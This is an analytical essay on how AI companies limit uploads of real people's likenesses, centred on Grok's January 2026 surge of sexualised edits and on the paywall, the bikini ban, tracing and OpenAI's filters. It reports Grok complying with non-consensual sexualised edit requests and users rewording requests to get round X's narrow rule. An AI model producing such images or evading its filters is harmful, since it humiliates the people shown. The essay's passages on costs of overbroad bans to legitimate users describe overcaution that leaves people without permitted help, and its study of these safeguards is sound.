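OpenAI later loosened the rule. Its *Creating with Sora safely* says that users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates it to 23 March 2026. The looser rule did not last long. A notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that Sora was no longer available as of 26 April 2026.

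OpenAI changed its rule about the same kind of upload more than once, but its accounts of the rules don't include the number of harmful videos under each one, so the changes don't make a useful natural experiment. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the model, the filters and the audience also changed.

Cameo is stronger evidence of consent than attestation because the person in the video has to take part. With attestation, OpenAI relies on the word of the person uploading the photo, and someone who wants to humiliate a colleague can lie. Asking may still make a careless user reconsider, and a false answer gives OpenAI a clear reason to close the account. OpenAI seems to have recognised the difference, since it applied stricter filters to these photo uploads than to cameos.

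OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, its voice-copying program, in March 2024 but gave it only to a small group of partners. The program needed just 15 seconds of someone's speech, so it could have copied almost anyone who had left a long voicemail. There is no public count of the fraud this limit prevented. Other companies already offered voice cloning, so some would-be fraudsters probably used those services instead.

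In May 2026, Google withheld speech editing, a related ability, from Gemini Omni Flash. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) reports that Google released the model to paying subscribers of its Gemini app and for free in YouTube Shorts. Before people could make an avatar that looked and sounded like them, they had to record themselves and read out a series of numbers. That should make it harder to create an avatar of someone else from an existing video.

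Google never offered speech editing to the public in this model, so we can't compare exposure before and after the restriction. The restriction keeps exposure from that feature at zero as long as it holds, but it doesn't stop someone from making a video with Gemini and changing the speech with another company's software.

### Grok's limits in January 2026

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Grok, because xAI restricted an input that people were already misusing in public. Grok has an account on X, which xAI owns. After xAI introduced image editing there in December 2025, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

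On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports The New York Times' estimate that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted in the next nine days sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that covered men, women and children, and estimated three million images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The group counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so its total may include some that people made of themselves.

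On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still make images in the separate Grok app without a subscription. About a week later, X said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit images of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" (TechSpot, 2026).

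*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European campaign group AI Forensics, compares Grok's images from before and after the paywall. For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine Reuters reporters sent Grok photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Fontana and colleagues collected their conversations after both limits were in place.

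| Period | Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days before 31 December | Conger and colleagues | All images posted by Grok on X | 311,762 |
| 31 December to 8 January | Conger and colleagues | All images posted by Grok on X | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
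| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | The same share | Below 10% |
| 14 to 16 January | Reuters | Test requests that the Grok chatbot fulfilled | 45 of 55 |
| 27 to 28 January | Reuters | Test requests that the Grok chatbot fulfilled | 29 of 43 |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Share of image conversations on X with a confirmed abusive request and result | About 3% |

The paywall probably greatly reduced the number of images. Verified accounts, which generally belong to paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making as many images as before and nobody subscribed just to get access, the total would have fallen by about 78%. Conger and colleagues also report a significant drop.

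The paywall doesn't so easily explain why the share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, unless subscribers asked for such images much less often than other users. AI Forensics infers that xAI had added some safeguards. If so, they were working by 13 or 14 January, around or slightly before the time X announced the wider block.

Together, the two changes could have cut the number of images showing people in minimal attire by roughly 96%. Before the limits, 53 of every 100 images were of this kind. If only 22 images remained for every 100 before, and fewer than 10% of those were of this kind, about two would be left. This is a rough estimate, and some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The craze had started with one man's joke and might have faded just as quickly, and several governments were investigating by then. There was no similar network without limits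 for comparison.

The 3% found by Fontana and colleagues covers only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The earlier 53% includes any picture of someone in minimal attire, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that abuse fell. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

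All 1,526 cases came after X said it had blocked such edits, so the second limit didn't fully work. There may have been more cases, because the researchers couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of those images because they were abusive. If all 1,436 conversations contained abusive images, the rate would be 5.8%.

Some requests may have got past X's restriction because of how X worded the rule. X had named bikinis as its example, yet only 5.2% of the cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, while 60.4% involved making the clothes more revealing in some way. Conger and colleagues had noticed in January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Without earlier data, nobody can say how many users changed their requests to get round the rule. Fontana and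 colleagues recommend that safeguards take into account the whole conversation and the sexualised effect of an edit, since a request to change a dress can look harmless without the photograph.

Grok's app and website were a larger gap. In the reporters' tests after X announced its limits, the chatbot complied with 82% of requests in the first round and 67% in the second, though with so few requests the drop could be chance. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters results, says that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly the same requests. Better safeguards were therefore possible when xAI released the feature.

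Limits on new images also did not remove those already posted. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct URL. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised images of celebrities.

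### Whether people just use something else

Critics of restrictions can point out that other products accept the same photographs. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of sexualised AI images on X goes much further than Grok. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found many downloadable models for making images of people without their consent. They also cite a study that found a new US law did not suppress activity on three forums for such images. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also avoid the developer's filters and account checks.

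These alternatives existed before Grok's image editor but had not produced nearly as many images on X. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The difference is large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because a video usually takes more work than an edited photograph.

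Convenience probably explains much of it. In the past, someone had to find a suitable tool, get a photograph of the victim, make the image and publish it elsewhere. With Grok, all of this took one reply to a post. Someone acting on a cruel impulse may give up if it takes four steps, so a limit on a popular product can prevent many harmful images even though it probably won't stop the most determined people.

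The size of this effect depends on how many people switch to other services. If a limit stops 1,000 abusive edits on one service and people make 400 of them elsewhere, it prevents 600 overall. None of the Grok studies measured how many people switched. Researchers could estimate this by checking whether traffic to other image-editing services rose when X introduced its limits.

Switching may be easier when the user wants information rather than an image to post in public. To study Grok's victims, Fontana and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, on their own computers. It named the public figures in the conversations, and 84.9% of the names in a sample were correct. Some of the names may have come from the text of the posts, and the model would probably do worse with private people. Even so, OpenAI's refusals to name people have no effect on someone using another model. A user seeking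 dangerous instructions may not need another product, because text jailbreaks often work at least as well as those in pictures or speech.

Restricting an ability can be worthwhile even if people eventually get it elsewhere, because the delay prevents some harm and gives developers time to build protections. OpenAI released Sora 2 more than nine months after the first Sora, and it included cameo, a feature that let people consent to the use of their likeness. If an open-weight model offers the same ability after three months, the direct benefit of the restriction lasts only three months, but the consent system can protect people on the developer's own product for longer.

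### Paywalls and tracing

xAI's first limit on X was to charge for image generation. Lawfare contrasts this with Google's decision to switch off a Gemini image feature until it had fixed a much less serious problem. AI Forensics similarly says that X made money from the restriction instead of removing the ability. Paying for a subscription does not show that the person in the photograph has consented.

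A paywall can still reduce harm by excluding casual users, as the fall in Grok's output suggests. But it excludes a student who wants to restore a family photograph as readily as someone who wants to harass a classmate, and the harasser may be more willing to pay. If X applied its rule consistently, all 839 people behind the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed were paying customers.

Payment makes users easier to trace, because a subscription usually links an account to a bank card. OpenAI also built internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Tracing happens after the harm, but it can help a company stop the same person from doing it again.

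In the researchers' sample of 1,526 confirmed Grok cases, 170 people had more than one case and together accounted for 56.2% of the total. If X had suspended each of them after the first, it could have prevented about 690 cases, or 45% of the total. The actual number would depend on how quickly X found the first case and whether people opened new accounts.

Tracing helps only if the company acts on what it finds. In a 2024 experiment that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images on X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images that the researchers reported for copyright infringement. A victim who reports an image therefore has little reason to expect that X will suspend the person who made it.

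### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Most people affected by a broad restriction have done nothing wrong. About 97% of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues analysed contained no confirmed abuse, and a ban on all image requests would have blocked those conversations too. Artists told OpenAI that using real people in Sora was a powerful creative tool, but OpenAI then withheld the feature from most of them.

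Restricting access is harder to justify when the feature gives people something they can't easily get another way, such as the descriptions of faces that Be My AI's testers wanted. Without them, a blind woman can't find out what she looks like in a photo before she posts it, which most people take for granted. That is a greater loss than the entertainment a sighted person misses when they can't use Grok to put a friend in a funny costume.

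Narrower limits can reduce this drawback, such as allowing a model to describe a face but not name the person, or Google's use of self-recorded avatars. These limits are harder to enforce than a complete ban because the product has to distinguish between permitted and forbidden uses of the same kind of upload.

### Filters as an alternative

Developers can also keep an input widely available by screening each request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), software checks each request to the company's image generator before generation begins. A model trained on OpenAI's policies then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

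OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke OpenAI's policy, and the filters caught 658 of them, or 96.1%. In the "thinking" mode, where the model reasons about a request before making an image, the filters caught only 87.5% of the forbidden images. But the model made far fewer of them in that mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In both modes, slightly less than 1% of all test images were forbidden and got past the filters.

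A filter that catches 96.1% of harmful images reduces exposure about as much as restricting the product to one user in 26, assuming misuse is as common among those users as among everyone else. The filter is very attractive because it lets the other users keep access, though it blocks some harmless requests by mistake. However, OpenAI's 96.1% result may not apply to edits of real people's photographs, because its system card has no separate score for uploads.

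Persistent users are also more likely to get past a filter. In the standard mode, each of OpenAI's test prompts had about a 0.9% chance of producing a forbidden image that the filters missed. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 58% chance of getting at least one such image. Suspending the account after ten attempts would reduce that chance to about 8%. OpenAI says it suspends the accounts of some users who repeatedly try to misuse the image generator for biological harm.

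The number of harmless requests a filter blocks depends on how common abuse is. According to the Sora 2 card, the filters for sexual content involving a real person's likeness blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and 2.4% of harmless ones. If a filter with the same error rates screened 10,000 image requests, and 3% of them were abusive, as in the Grok sample, it would block about 295 of the 300 abusive requests and about 233 harmless ones. A complete ban would block all 300 abusive requests and all 9,700 harmless ones.

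If only one request in 10,000 were abusive, the same filter would block about 240 harmless requests to stop that one. Developers would then have a stronger case for using the filter to flag requests for a closer check instead of blocking them.
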